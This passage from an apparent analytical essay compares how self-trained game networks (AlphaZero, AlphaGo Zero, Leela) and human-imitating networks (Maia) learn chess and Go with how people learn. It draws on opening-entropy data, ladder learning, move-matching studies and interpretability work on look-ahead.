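Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th move, and the sum covers all 20. If a player always makes the same first move, the entropy is 0 bits. If all 20 are equally likely, the entropy is −20 × (1/20) × log₂(1/20) = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power *H* converts the entropy back into a number of moves, so an entropy of 2 bits represents as much variety as four equally likely moves.

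The entropy of AlphaZero's first moves fell during training. It was 4.32 bits before training and 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits after a million steps in three training runs, equivalent to about seven or eight equally likely moves. Among human players, it rose from 0.33 bits in games from before 1800, when nearly everyone played 1. e4, to 1.87 bits in top-level games at the end of the twentieth century. That is an increase from about 1.3 to 3.7 equally likely moves.

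People broadened their repertoire while AlphaZero narrowed its own, but this comparison has several problems as evidence against the idea that AlphaZero follows the human path. The first is that early records are scarce. The team had only 135 games from before 1800, the oldest from 1475. If 94% of games begin with one move and 6% with another, the entropy is 0.33 bits, and 6% of 135 is about eight games. The starting point of the human trend may therefore depend on very few exceptions.

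AlphaZero's final entropy of 2.8 to 3.0 bits may exaggerate how many openings it would seriously consider, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero considers more openings than a grandmaster does. To make self-play more varied, the program mixes random noise into the policy's move probabilities. For the first 30 moves, counting both sides' moves, it also chooses at random in proportion to the search's visit counts instead of always playing the most visited move. The network learns from these searches, so it keeps giving some probability to every first move, including poor ones. Together, these small probabilities can raise the entropy substantially. A player who made one move 81% of the time and each of the other 19 moves 1% of the time would have an entropy of 1.5 bits.

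The biggest problem is that the two series start at different stages of learning. AlphaZero's entropy could only go down, because it started with random weights, which put it close to the maximum. People who had just learned the rules probably also tried many different first moves, but their games are not in the archive. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the human records mostly show the collective knowledge of fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner. The human figure also describes a population. A thousand players who each always play their own favourite opening can have a high entropy as a group, even though each player's entropy is zero.

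The opening data show that AlphaZero did not repeat the recorded history of chess, but they provide much less evidence about whether it learned like an individual person.

### Four runs and two replies

The Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most important openings, allows a more specific comparison. It begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, and Black then has two main replies. The traditional one is 3…a6, a pawn move that attacks White's bishop. The other is the Berlin defence, 3…Nf6, which brings out a knight. Chess theorists long considered the Berlin slightly worse. Doggers writes that it became popular at the top level only after Kramnik used it successfully in his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov. Many experts now consider the two replies equally good.

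McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights and recorded the probability of each reply after a million steps.

| Training run | 3…Nf6 (Berlin) | 3…a6 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two of the four runs came to strongly prefer the Berlin, and the other two the traditional move, which people had favored for most of the opening's history. In the run that the team examined most closely, the network adopted the Berlin after about 100,000 steps, soon after it had mastered the basics, without first favoring the traditional move for a long time as people did. But we can't call this the network's natural order of development, because half the runs ended up with the traditional move.

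The split does not mean that the order of learning is arbitrary. The probe results were similar in a second run, and the journal version's value regression shows the same general sequence when averaged across three runs. The runs diverged over two moves of nearly equal strength, where a small early difference could determine which one a network came to favor. If a network happens to play one reply more often, it gets more practice in the positions that follow, which may make that reply look better still. A network would be much less likely to end up valuing a knight above a queen, because it would keep losing games.

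Nenad Tomašev, a member of the team, told Doggers that he had wanted to know whether chess theory has a "natural" progression, meaning that people would discover the same ideas in the same order if history restarted. Human history can't be rerun, but AlphaZero can start from scratch as often as its developers like, so he called it a "Petri dish" for the question. He said that its training runs agree to some extent, but not completely. Human chess history is only one run. It may differ from AlphaZero's development because people and AlphaZero learn differently, but the difference may also be no larger than that between two runs of the same learner.

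### AlphaGo Zero and the ladder

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go, departed more clearly from the human order. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a training run of about three days. At three hours, AlphaGo Zero greedily captured stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, it had moved on to the fundamentals of life-and-death (whether a group of stones can avoid capture), influence (the effect of stones on the area around them) and territory. By 70 hours, it played balanced games with several battles going on at once.

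It also found standard human corner sequences, called joseki, during training, though it did not progress steadily from bad ones to good ones. At ten hours, its favourite corner sequence included a weak move. At 47 hours, it most often played one that is also common among professionals, and later it favoured a new variation.

The resemblance to a human learner is suggestive, but there is little evidence for the three stages. The paper illustrates each stage with a single game, played at about 0.4 seconds a move. The researchers liken the game played after three hours of training to a beginner's, but they did not compare it with a collection of beginners' games.

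Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only "much later in training", although they are among the first things people learn in Go.

Go players place stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as at least one point next to it is empty, and the opponent captures it by filling the last empty point. A ladder starts when the attacker leaves a stone with only one empty point beside it. The defender extends to that point, making a group of two stones with two empty points beside it. The attacker fills one of them, so the defender has to extend again, at a right angle to the previous move. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If no other stones are in the way, it reaches the edge, where the defender can't extend any further and the attacker captures the whole group.

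But if one of the defender's stones is already in the path, the fleeing group connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker with a trail of badly placed stones. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore determine whether starting the ladder was a very good move or a very bad one. Reading a ladder to the end may mean looking 50 or more moves ahead. Amateurs can do it because almost every move is forced and the pattern repeats, so they just follow the diagonal with their eyes.

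Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt AlphaZero's method for Go at Facebook and trained a network on about 20 million self-play games. Like AlphaGo Zero, the network learned ladders slowly, and it never fully mastered them. An earlier prototype beat four of the world's top 30 professionals by 20 games to none. In some of those games, its estimated chance of winning suddenly collapsed, which the researchers attribute to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals could not keep their advantage. So a program can be stronger than any human player and still be unreliable at ladders, which Facebook AI (2019) described as typically understood by beginners.

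The team also tested the network on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, the network's ladder play generally improved while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) stayed the same. When the researchers lowered the rate, ladder play got worse before it recovered. Most people who understand ladders do not temporarily lose the skill later. This suggests that the network had learned something more fragile than the general rule that a person learns.

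### Why ladders come late

Tian and colleagues blame the amount of look-ahead that ladders require. Each simulated line in the tree search adds one new position to the tree, so a search needs at least 50 lines along the same path to reach the end of a 50-move ladder. If the network hasn't yet learned which moves are forced, most of the lines follow other moves. Ladder play generally improved when the team increased the number of lines per move from 1,600 to 6,400, which gives this explanation some support, though the network still made mistakes.

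Go programmers proposed other reasons soon after AlphaGo Zero appeared, in the mailing-list thread *AlphaGo Zero* (2017). One contributor suggested that when neither side in self-play understands ladders, the result of a ladder is practically a coin toss, so the network gets little useful information from it. A human beginner soon loses a large group to an opponent who does understand ladders.

The same contributor noted that ladders depend on stones that are far apart. A convolutional layer combines each point only with its neighbours, so information needs many layers to cross the board. A similar limit appears in chess, where McGrath and colleagues found a pattern in AlphaZero's first block that covered only diagonal moves of up to three squares. Longer ones appeared in later blocks. The network is deep enough to carry information across the board, but many layers must be trained to work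 together before that information is useful.

His last suggestion was that ladders are hard to learn gradually. In life-and-death problems, a network can begin with small, easy groups and move on to larger ones. Ladders are harder to learn in steps like this, because a network that follows the diagonal correctly most of the way but misses the stone at the end still gets the answer completely wrong.

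The Economist gave a simpler reason, that AlphaGo Zero cannot extrapolate. People see a few steps of the pattern and extend it. The claim is too sweeping, since the network sensibly evaluates many positions it has never seen. But a person can learn "keep going along the diagonal" as a rule that applies at any length, while a network with a fixed number of layers has to build the equivalent out of many local steps.

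These explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably right. Several concern the network's architecture or its training on games against itself, which are differences in how AlphaZero and people learn. So in this case the order of learning does provide evidence about the mechanism, and it suggests that the mechanism is not human-like.

### Which people?

All these comparisons depend on there being a human order of learning, which McGrath and colleagues did not measure. They use regression to track AlphaZero checkpoint by checkpoint, but for people they only observe that simple piece values are among the first things a beginner learns.

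Beginners learn piece values first because somebody tells them. Coaches and books start with the nine-five-three-three-one scale, so few people have to work it out from their own losses. The human order is therefore partly a curriculum, which experienced players designed to be easy to teach and quickly useful. Go teachers likewise explain ladders early, and a proverb advises people who don't know ladders not to play Go. Someone who knew only the rules and had no teacher might capture stones greedily for months before noticing how a ladder works. AlphaZero agrees with people about material and AlphaGo Zero disagrees with them about ladders, but both comparisons are partly with the order in which people are taught.

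A program's learning can also be compared with the history of the game. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, compared the program with a whole culture when they wrote that it accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days, whereas the remark about greedy captures at three hours compares it with one beginner. Beginners today don't repeat the history of Go or chess. A new chess player can learn the Berlin defence in the first year, although grandmasters took generations to appreciate it.

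Psychologists have studied chess players for decades, but mostly to find out how strong players differ from weak ones. In the 1970s, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Strong players did far better than weak ones with positions from real games, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that experts recognise familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", as single units. Later researchers, including Fernand Gobet, developed this idea into computer models of how people learn.

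Chunks are relevant to whether networks and people have similar concepts, but the memory experiments do not show whether a player understood king safety before mobility. Comparing players at different ratings also gives only indirect evidence. If players rated 1200 neglect king safety and players rated 1800 do not, that suggests an order, but the two groups are different people, and many of the weaker players will never reach 1800.

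AlphaZero may resemble people in looking further ahead as it improves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of a network that imitates human players, cites 2023 work by van Opheusden and colleagues showing that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. If McGrath and colleagues are right about the tree search, AlphaZero does too, because its policy learns which moves to ignore. This similarity wouldn't show whether AlphaZero and people learn concepts in the same order.

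Researchers who study human learning also rarely know what their participants have already seen. Nobody can reconstruct the lessons, books and casual advice that shaped the order in which a club player learned ideas, whereas AlphaZero's developers could in principle list every game it has played. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025), which presents a chunking model of how people form concepts in chess, literature and music, notes that attempts to control people's "training data" have often relied on artificial material such as new geometrical shapes. Its own method is meant to provide that control with complex, real-life material.

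A fairer test would give people and checkpoints the same task. Researchers could follow a group of beginners for several years, regularly ask them who is winning in a fixed set of positions, and fit the same six-concept model to their answers. The most informative beginners would be those who know the rules but have had no instruction, as AlphaZero does when it starts training. It would be hard to keep them uninstructed for that long, because other people would eventually tell them basic things such as the value of a queen.

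## Does a half-trained network play like a weak human?

Kramnik described AlphaZero's early checkpoints as losing material in complicated positions and underestimating attacks, which could also describe many club players. But two players with the same weakness can still choose different moves, because most positions allow many different mistakes. If AlphaZero's moves change as a person's do with improvement, an early checkpoint's moves should match those of weak players better than those of strong ones, and a later checkpoint should show the reverse.

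### Leela and the amateurs

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) ran this test with Leela Chess Zero, the open-source project that uses AlphaZero's method. It used eight versions from one generation of Leela, ranging from close to random play to extremely strong. Leela's developers rate these versions on their own scale, so Leela 1600 is not necessarily as strong as a person rated 1600.

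The human moves came from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is 1525. The team sorted games into nine groups by the players' rating, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each group. They left out each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per group. A version's match rate is the share of positions in which it chose the person's move. With 30 legal moves, a random player would score about 3%.

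Each version's match rate was nearly the same for every group of players. Leela 2700, for example, matched 40% of the moves at each of the ratings 1100, 1500 and 1900. No version matched more than 46% of any group's moves.

The results faintly show the expected pattern, since the weaker versions did best at predicting players rated 1100 and the strongest did best at predicting players rated 1900. But a version's own strength affected its accuracy far more than the strength of the players did. Leela 1000's accuracy never exceeded 26.3%, even on the weakest players, and Leela 2700 predicted those players much better.

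Stockfish gave a similar result. CSSLab, the Toronto research group behind the study, weakened it in the usual way, by limiting how many moves ahead it could search. Every version still matched the moves of strong players better than those of weak players. The group wrote that a weakened Stockfish seems to play "regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in" (CSSLab, 2020).

A strong engine can predict weak players because even weak players make plenty of good moves. Many positions have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece. All the programs matched people's moves more often when the best move was much better than the second best.

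*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with three versions of Leela and three groups of players. This time the curves were not flat, as each version matched about 40% of moves in the weakest group and 47% to 49% in the strongest. But the three versions had almost the same match rates, so again none was specific to a human level. Leela 2200 did much better here than in the 2020 study, where it peaked at 37%, so the two teams can hardly have used the same network in the same way. Whether the curves are flat may depend on such details, but neither study found a version of Leela that plays like a weak human in particular.

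### Maia, a network that imitates people

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also built a network, Maia, that does play at a human level. It has the same kind of architecture as Leela, but it learns from human games to predict a person's next move. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one rating group. Leela needs no more games than that to get from random moves to superhuman play.

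| Network | Players it matched best | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 1600 | 1100 | 31.4% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each Maia best predicted the moves of players at or slightly above the level it had trained on, and its match rate fell for weaker and stronger players. The lowest match rate for any Maia, 46% for Maia 1900 on players rated 1100, equaled the highest for any Leela on any group. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did. Blunders matter most here because a network and a human can choose the same good move simply because it is good.

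This kind of network can play like a weak human if it learns from weak humans' games, but it doesn't go through that stage when it learns from self-play. The Maias trained on the lowest and highest rating groups chose the same move in 65% of positions, while Leela 1000 and Leela 3200 agreed in only 28%. Part of the difference is due to Leela covering a much wider range of strength. Even so, amateurs seem to improve by changing a minority of their moves, whereas Leela starts far from human play and gets closer to it as it gets stronger.

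Tree search affects the comparison too. When the team let Maia explore just ten simulated lines before choosing a move, its match rate fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. But *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that a search adapted to the task slightly raised the match rate of Allie, a later imitator of human play, from 55.7% to 55.9%.

### Predicting professional Go players

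Silver and colleagues at DeepMind had already compared AlphaGo Zero's self-taught Go network with one of the same architecture that they trained on human games. They measured how often each network's top-ranked move matched the one a professional had played. The human-trained network matched 54.3% of the time, while AlphaGo Zero's network, after three days of self-play, matched 49.0% of the time. AlphaGo Zero had nevertheless become the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training.

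Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". A gap of five points is weak evidence for that, because a network that had never seen a human game still chose the professional's move about half the time, in a game that often has hundreds of legal moves. The result does show that predicting human moves and beating human players are separate skills.

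A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, matched professionals' moves slightly more often, at 51.3%. Its play was evidently no less like professionals' than the smaller network's, despite the longer training, although its size may account for the gain. Silver and colleagues tracked accuracy throughout the three-day run, but only against professionals' moves, so their data can't show whether AlphaGo Zero played like an amateur earlier in training.

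### Is move-matching too strict?

A match rate of 46% should be judged against a maximum below 100%, because people with the same rating often choose different moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result so far, 57.1% for its network Maia-3. On the same positions, the original Maia scored 51.6%. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, scored 53.7%, slightly above both Maia and its successor Maia-2.

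Disagreement among people also makes the test unfair to weak programs, because a strong program can predict weak players' moves better than a real weak player does. Suppose that in some position 60% of players rated 1100 find the right move, while 20% make one mistake and 20% make another. A program that always finds the right move will match 60% of these players. A randomly chosen player from the same group will match, on average, only 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44%, of them. So the fact that stronger versions beat Leela 1000 at predicting amateurs is only weak evidence that it doesn't play like one.

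Comparing moves with Maia's is fairer than using the raw match rate, because it does not penalise half-trained networks for making human mistakes. In each position, Maia 1100 picks roughly the most popular move at its level, so we can measure how often people and the networks choose the same move. Going by the study's figures, people in each rating group played Maia 1100's move in somewhere between 46% and 51% of positions. Leela 1000 did so in 32% and Leela 1600 in 39%, so these early versions are further from typical weak play than the people in the study are. Leela 2200, at 48%, is within the human range, and Leela 3200, at 57%, is above it.

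Leela 1000 agreed with Maia 1100 slightly more than with Maia 1900 (32% to 28%), while Leela 3200 agreed more with Maia 1900 (63% to 57%). These differences are in the direction we would expect if Leela developed the way people do, but they are small.

Rating is also a crude description of how someone plays. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that could identify individual players from a few of their games, and that predicted a player's moves better after extra training on that player's games. *Matilda* (2026) describes a program that learns a separate list of numbers for each player. Among club players, these numbers were only weakly related to rating (*r*² = 0.12). This is partly expected, because the underlying network can already take rating into account. But it fits the idea that people of equal strength differ in ways that ratings don't measure, so "playing like a 1500" may not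 describe any particular person.

The study has a more serious gap at the bottom of the rating scale. The main test groups start at 1100, and only 5% of Lichess players are rated below 1000, so the data include few people who have just learned the rules. The earliest versions of Leela may be weaker than anyone in the data, and they could resemble true novices without the study detecting it. Also, no one matched Leela's versions to the stages Kramnik described, so it isn't clear which version, if any, corresponds to the stage when AlphaZero had learned about material but not king safety.

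The Maia study is therefore strong evidence that half-trained networks don't choose moves like human club players, but much weaker evidence that they learn chess concepts in a different order from people. A network could learn about material before king safety, as people seem to, and still lose pieces in positions where people would keep theirs.

### Why the imitators play badly

The original Maias were separate networks, and their predictions were not very consistent with one another. One Maia might predict the right move in a position, the next a blunder, and the one after that the right move again. Tang and colleagues replaced them with Maia-2, a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2, compared with 1% for the original Maias.

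AlphaZero's checkpoints have different weights, but researchers can make a network with a rating input, such as Maia-2, play better or worse without changing its weights. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used this to investigate whether Maia-2 blunders at low settings because it fails to represent the relevant facts about the position or because it represents them but doesn't act on them.

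Researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest skill setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They then trained linear probes to detect 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were right about 96% of the time at every skill setting.

Next, the team retrained only the final layer, which converts the activations into a score for each move. At ratings below 1200, this raised how often the model chose the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%. A new layer trained only on activations from the highest rating setting still chose the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest setting. The activations therefore contained the information needed for the right move when Maia-2 blundered.

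These figures come from positions the team selected because Maia-2 could already solve them at a higher setting, so they don't describe its play in general. The team also trained a separate final layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts.

Other studies found that a network's knowledge does vary with the level it imitates. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that probes recover many concepts more accurately from networks that imitate stronger players. If those were separate networks, like the original Maias, this is compatible with the results of *Playing Dumb*. What strong players know is less useful to a network trained only on weak players' games, whereas Maia-2 needs that knowledge for its higher settings. Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2's information about the overall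 evaluation of a position varied with its setting. Evaluating a position is a broader judgement than identifying the 172 concepts in *Playing Dumb*, all of which can be read directly from the current board.

The rating setting also affects which layers of the network most influence a move's score. Maia-3 is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and each of its layers contains attention heads, small units that pass information between squares. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, David Litman switched off the 128 heads of one Maia-3 network one at a time and measured how much the score of a given move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the change it caused. If a move depended equally on layers 2 and 6, the average would be 4.

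Litman raised the rating input from 700 to 2500 and looked at forks that attack the king and queen together. The average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces. About half of the increase for knight forks happened between ratings of 700 and 1000. One early head contributed a roughly constant amount throughout, while two later heads became four to eight times as influential on knight forks.

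Litman compares this with the finding that human experts plan further ahead, but using a deeper layer is not the same as planning further ahead. In his data, the shift was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one. Quiet moves and outright blunders also shifted to deeper layers, so part of the effect is unrelated to finding better moves.

None of these studies can show whether networks arrive at human concepts on their own, because the imitators learned from human games. That applies even to the features for forks and pins that Monroe and colleagues found in Maia-3. The imitators do show that weak play can have different causes. Early in AlphaZero's training, probes recover few concepts from any layer, so it probably plays badly at least partly because it hasn't yet learned to compute them. Maia-2 at a low setting has computed many of the relevant facts and blunders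 anyway. People probably blunder for both reasons, since a beginner may never have heard of a fork and a club player may know about forks and still miss one. We can't use Maia-2 to find out which is more common, because it learned from people's moves and had no record of what they knew.

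## Does a trained network choose its moves as strong players do?

Maia-2 sometimes blunders even though its activations contain the facts it needs to find the right move. To explain why a network chooses a move, researchers therefore have to change some of its activations partway through the computation and see whether the move changes.

Strong players use both recognition and calculation. A familiar pattern suggests a move, and the player then works out the replies: if I sacrifice here, he has to take, and then I have mate. AlphaZero's tree search calculates too, but people wrote that part of the program. Training may or may not have taught the network itself to calculate. When it outputs a move without search, it might be going by the look of the position or working out future moves inside its layers.

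### A mate in two

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs that a Leela network looks ahead, meaning that it represents future moves and uses them to choose its present one. This network is newer than the Leela networks in the Maia study. It learned from self-play games and reaches a Lichess rating of over 2600 without search. Like Maia-3, it is a transformer. It has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

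In one of their positions, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's king is in the corner and can't move to g8 because White's queen guards that square, so Black's h-pawn has to take the knight. That opens the file in front of the king, and White mates by moving the rook from d4 to h4. A player who doesn't see the rook move has no good reason to give up the knight.

To test whether the network represents the rook move internally, the team used activation patching. They made a small change to the position on h6, which lies between h4 and the king, and ran the network on both versions. Then they ran it on the original again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed version. If the knight move became less likely, the network's choice must have depended on the information at that square and layer.

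In an early layer, replacing the activations of h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In a late layer, the most important square was g6, where the knight lands, also as expected, because the network computes each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends. But in between, the most important square was h4, where the rook will give mate two turns later.

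The same pattern appeared across about 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the sacrifice is the first move, Black's capture the second and the mate the third. They measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that move's probability. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching whichever of the 61 remaining squares had the largest effect in each puzzle lowered them by 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%.

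The next step was to find how information about the rook move gets from h4 to g6, where the network uses it. Each attention head has 64 × 64, or 4,096, weights, which set how much each square takes in from every other square. In one head in layer 12, the weight that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's was the largest of all 4,096 in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, removing this one connection lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so it is probably only one of several routes.

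Other heads seem to compute which moves a piece could make from its future square. The team found 22 heads whose weights match the knight's moves, 27 that match the bishop's and 29 that match the rook's. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the information leaving the third move's destination square, only in the heads for the piece that would be standing there. This is roughly like letting a player imagine the rook on h4 without noticing what it attacks. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

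Finally, the team trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It takes the activations **h** of the first move's destination, *t*, and of each candidate square, *y*, and computes a score:

*s*(*y*) = (*U***h**<sub>*y*</sub>) · (*V***h**<sub>*t*</sub>)

*U* and *V* are the probe's learned tables of weights, and the probe predicts the square with the highest score. Its form copies the way an attention head calculates how much one square takes in from another. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. Unlike a probe alone, the patching experiments provide evidence that the network uses this information.

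These results come from a narrow set of positions. The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a smaller Leela network could solve, because look-ahead is more likely to matter in hard ones. They also removed those that the main network got wrong, because they would not have known which future moves to look for. Only 2.5% were left. In 83% of those, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square. So Leela looks ahead in some difficult tactical positions, but the experiments don't show how often it does so in an ordinary game. People don't calculate on every move either, so a claim that they look ahead would need the same restriction.

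### Calculation or recognition?

Strong players compare several lines, which takes more than looking ahead along one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela does this. Cruz (2025) tested it in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disturbing the activations on the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. The network seems to shift towards one plan when the other starts to look worse.

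Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh, which is the player's own fourth move. A probe for the seventh move's destination did poorly, though still better than on a random network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit. The attention head in layer 12 was involved here too. It responds strongly to a sequence in which a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there and the player then strikes somewhere else. The sequence can begin with the first move or a later one. The network therefore applies the same operation at different points in a line, which is some evidence that it hasn't just memorised individual positions.

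Neither study found that the squares of the opponent's moves had much direct effect on the choice, unless they were also squares of the player's own moves. A careful player spends a lot of time on the opponent's replies, since one good defence can ruin the plan, so this looks very unlike human calculation. Probes do find some information about the replies in Leela, so the result doesn't mean that it ignores them. Jenner and colleagues suggest that patching might miss their effect because the first move looks no worse if the network loses information about the opponent's best reply. They also note that the replies in these puzzles are usually obvious.

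The clearest difference is that a person considers lines one after another and can return to an earlier one to check it, while Leela's network processes a position in a single pass through its 15 layers. When there are two lines of the right type, the head in layer 12 seems to handle both at the same time without mixing them up. Cruz also found that this head matters more in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in those that don't. Nobody has reported that people use different parts of the brain to calculate mates and other tactics.

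Cruz concedes that these experiments don't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction is blurry in people as well. The knight sacrifice followed by mate on the open file is a standard attacking pattern, and an experienced player may spot it at once without being able to say whether they calculated it. Leela resembles a strong player in that it weighs alternatives and future moves influence its present one. Researchers can't yet say much more than that, because no one has described the full algorithm.

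### Solutions that the last layers reject

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found this in the same Leela network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised). They adapted the "logit lens", a technique for reading a language model's provisional answer at each layer. Normally, only the last layer's activations reach the policy output. The team switched off the layers after a chosen one, so that the policy output turned that layer's activations into move probabilities instead.

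The provisional moves improve unevenly with depth. In a tournament between the layers, numbered 0 to 14, layers 5 to 10 were all rated around 1,000 to 1,100. Layer 13 reached 1,670, and the complete network reached 2,268.

One of their examples has the same mating pattern as the position above, with the colours reversed. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, White's h-pawn takes it, and Black's rook gives mate on h6.

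| Layer | Most likely move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Queen to f2 | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | Queen takes on e5 | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | Queen takes on d2 | 26.0% | 7.6% |
| 6 | Knight sacrifice | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 9 | Queen check on g1 | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| 11 | Knight sacrifice | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| 13 | Knight sacrifice | 49.2% | 49.2% |
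| 14 (final) | Knight sacrifice | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a progression through chess heuristics of increasing complexity, from greedy captures to checks to the sacrifice. Layer 12 suggests some caution in reading the table as a player's train of thought. The top move at that layer, rook to h6, is the mating move played one turn too early. If the earlier experiments are a guide, the square h6 by then holds a lot of information about the rook's future arrival there. The readout can only express this as a probability of playing the move now. The provisional moves may therefore partly reflect what the network is computing, as well as what it would have played.

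In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first in some middle layer but not in the final one. The team calls these "forgotten puzzles". The complete network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The study's figures imply that about 450 of the 1,140 failures, or four in ten, were forgotten puzzles.

With so many layers, some might arrive at the right move by luck. The team therefore collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using nearly the same criteria that Jenner and colleagues had used for solved ones, and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. The results were similar, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could predict the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The team also looked at cases where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first in layer 13. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 made the move lose first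 place in 29.9% of these cases, which luck can't explain.

Of the solutions that Leela forgets in this collection, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68.3% of cases, the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Yet in 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value output rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. The policy and the value share all 15 layers, but the network computes the policy from the current position, before the move is made.

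Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers were too cautious. To test this, they took Stockfish 8's formulas for concepts such as king safety and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change them:

Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) × [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before)]

Here π(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, and *c* is the concept's value. If a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 20, the result is 7 − 6, or 1 point. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

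The team then changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network would give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the large collection. On the general set, it solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changing the activations in random directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but with the intervention the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The intervention must therefore have done more than stop the network from rejecting solutions it had already found. It made the network bolder in general, which helps in tactical puzzles. The team says it can't yet describe how the network implements this caution.

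The caution probably arose because positions like the forgotten puzzles were rare in training, so the network carried over a habit that works in most games. It does not come from a flaw in the training objective. When the team ran Leela's self-play search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the network would have learned to play the sacrifice if such positions had come up in training. Overall, the final layer does far more good than harm, as the jump from 1,670 to 2,268 shows. With enough search, the complete engine still finds the right move.

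People also sometimes see a good sacrifice but reject it as too risky and play something solid, usually because they can't calculate to the end or they imagine a defence that isn't there. But a player who had worked out a mate in two wouldn't reject it to keep their own king safe, since the mate would end the game. Nearly a quarter of the forgotten puzzles are mates in two, and in those cases Leela's failure looks more like a habit overriding a hunch than a considered decision.

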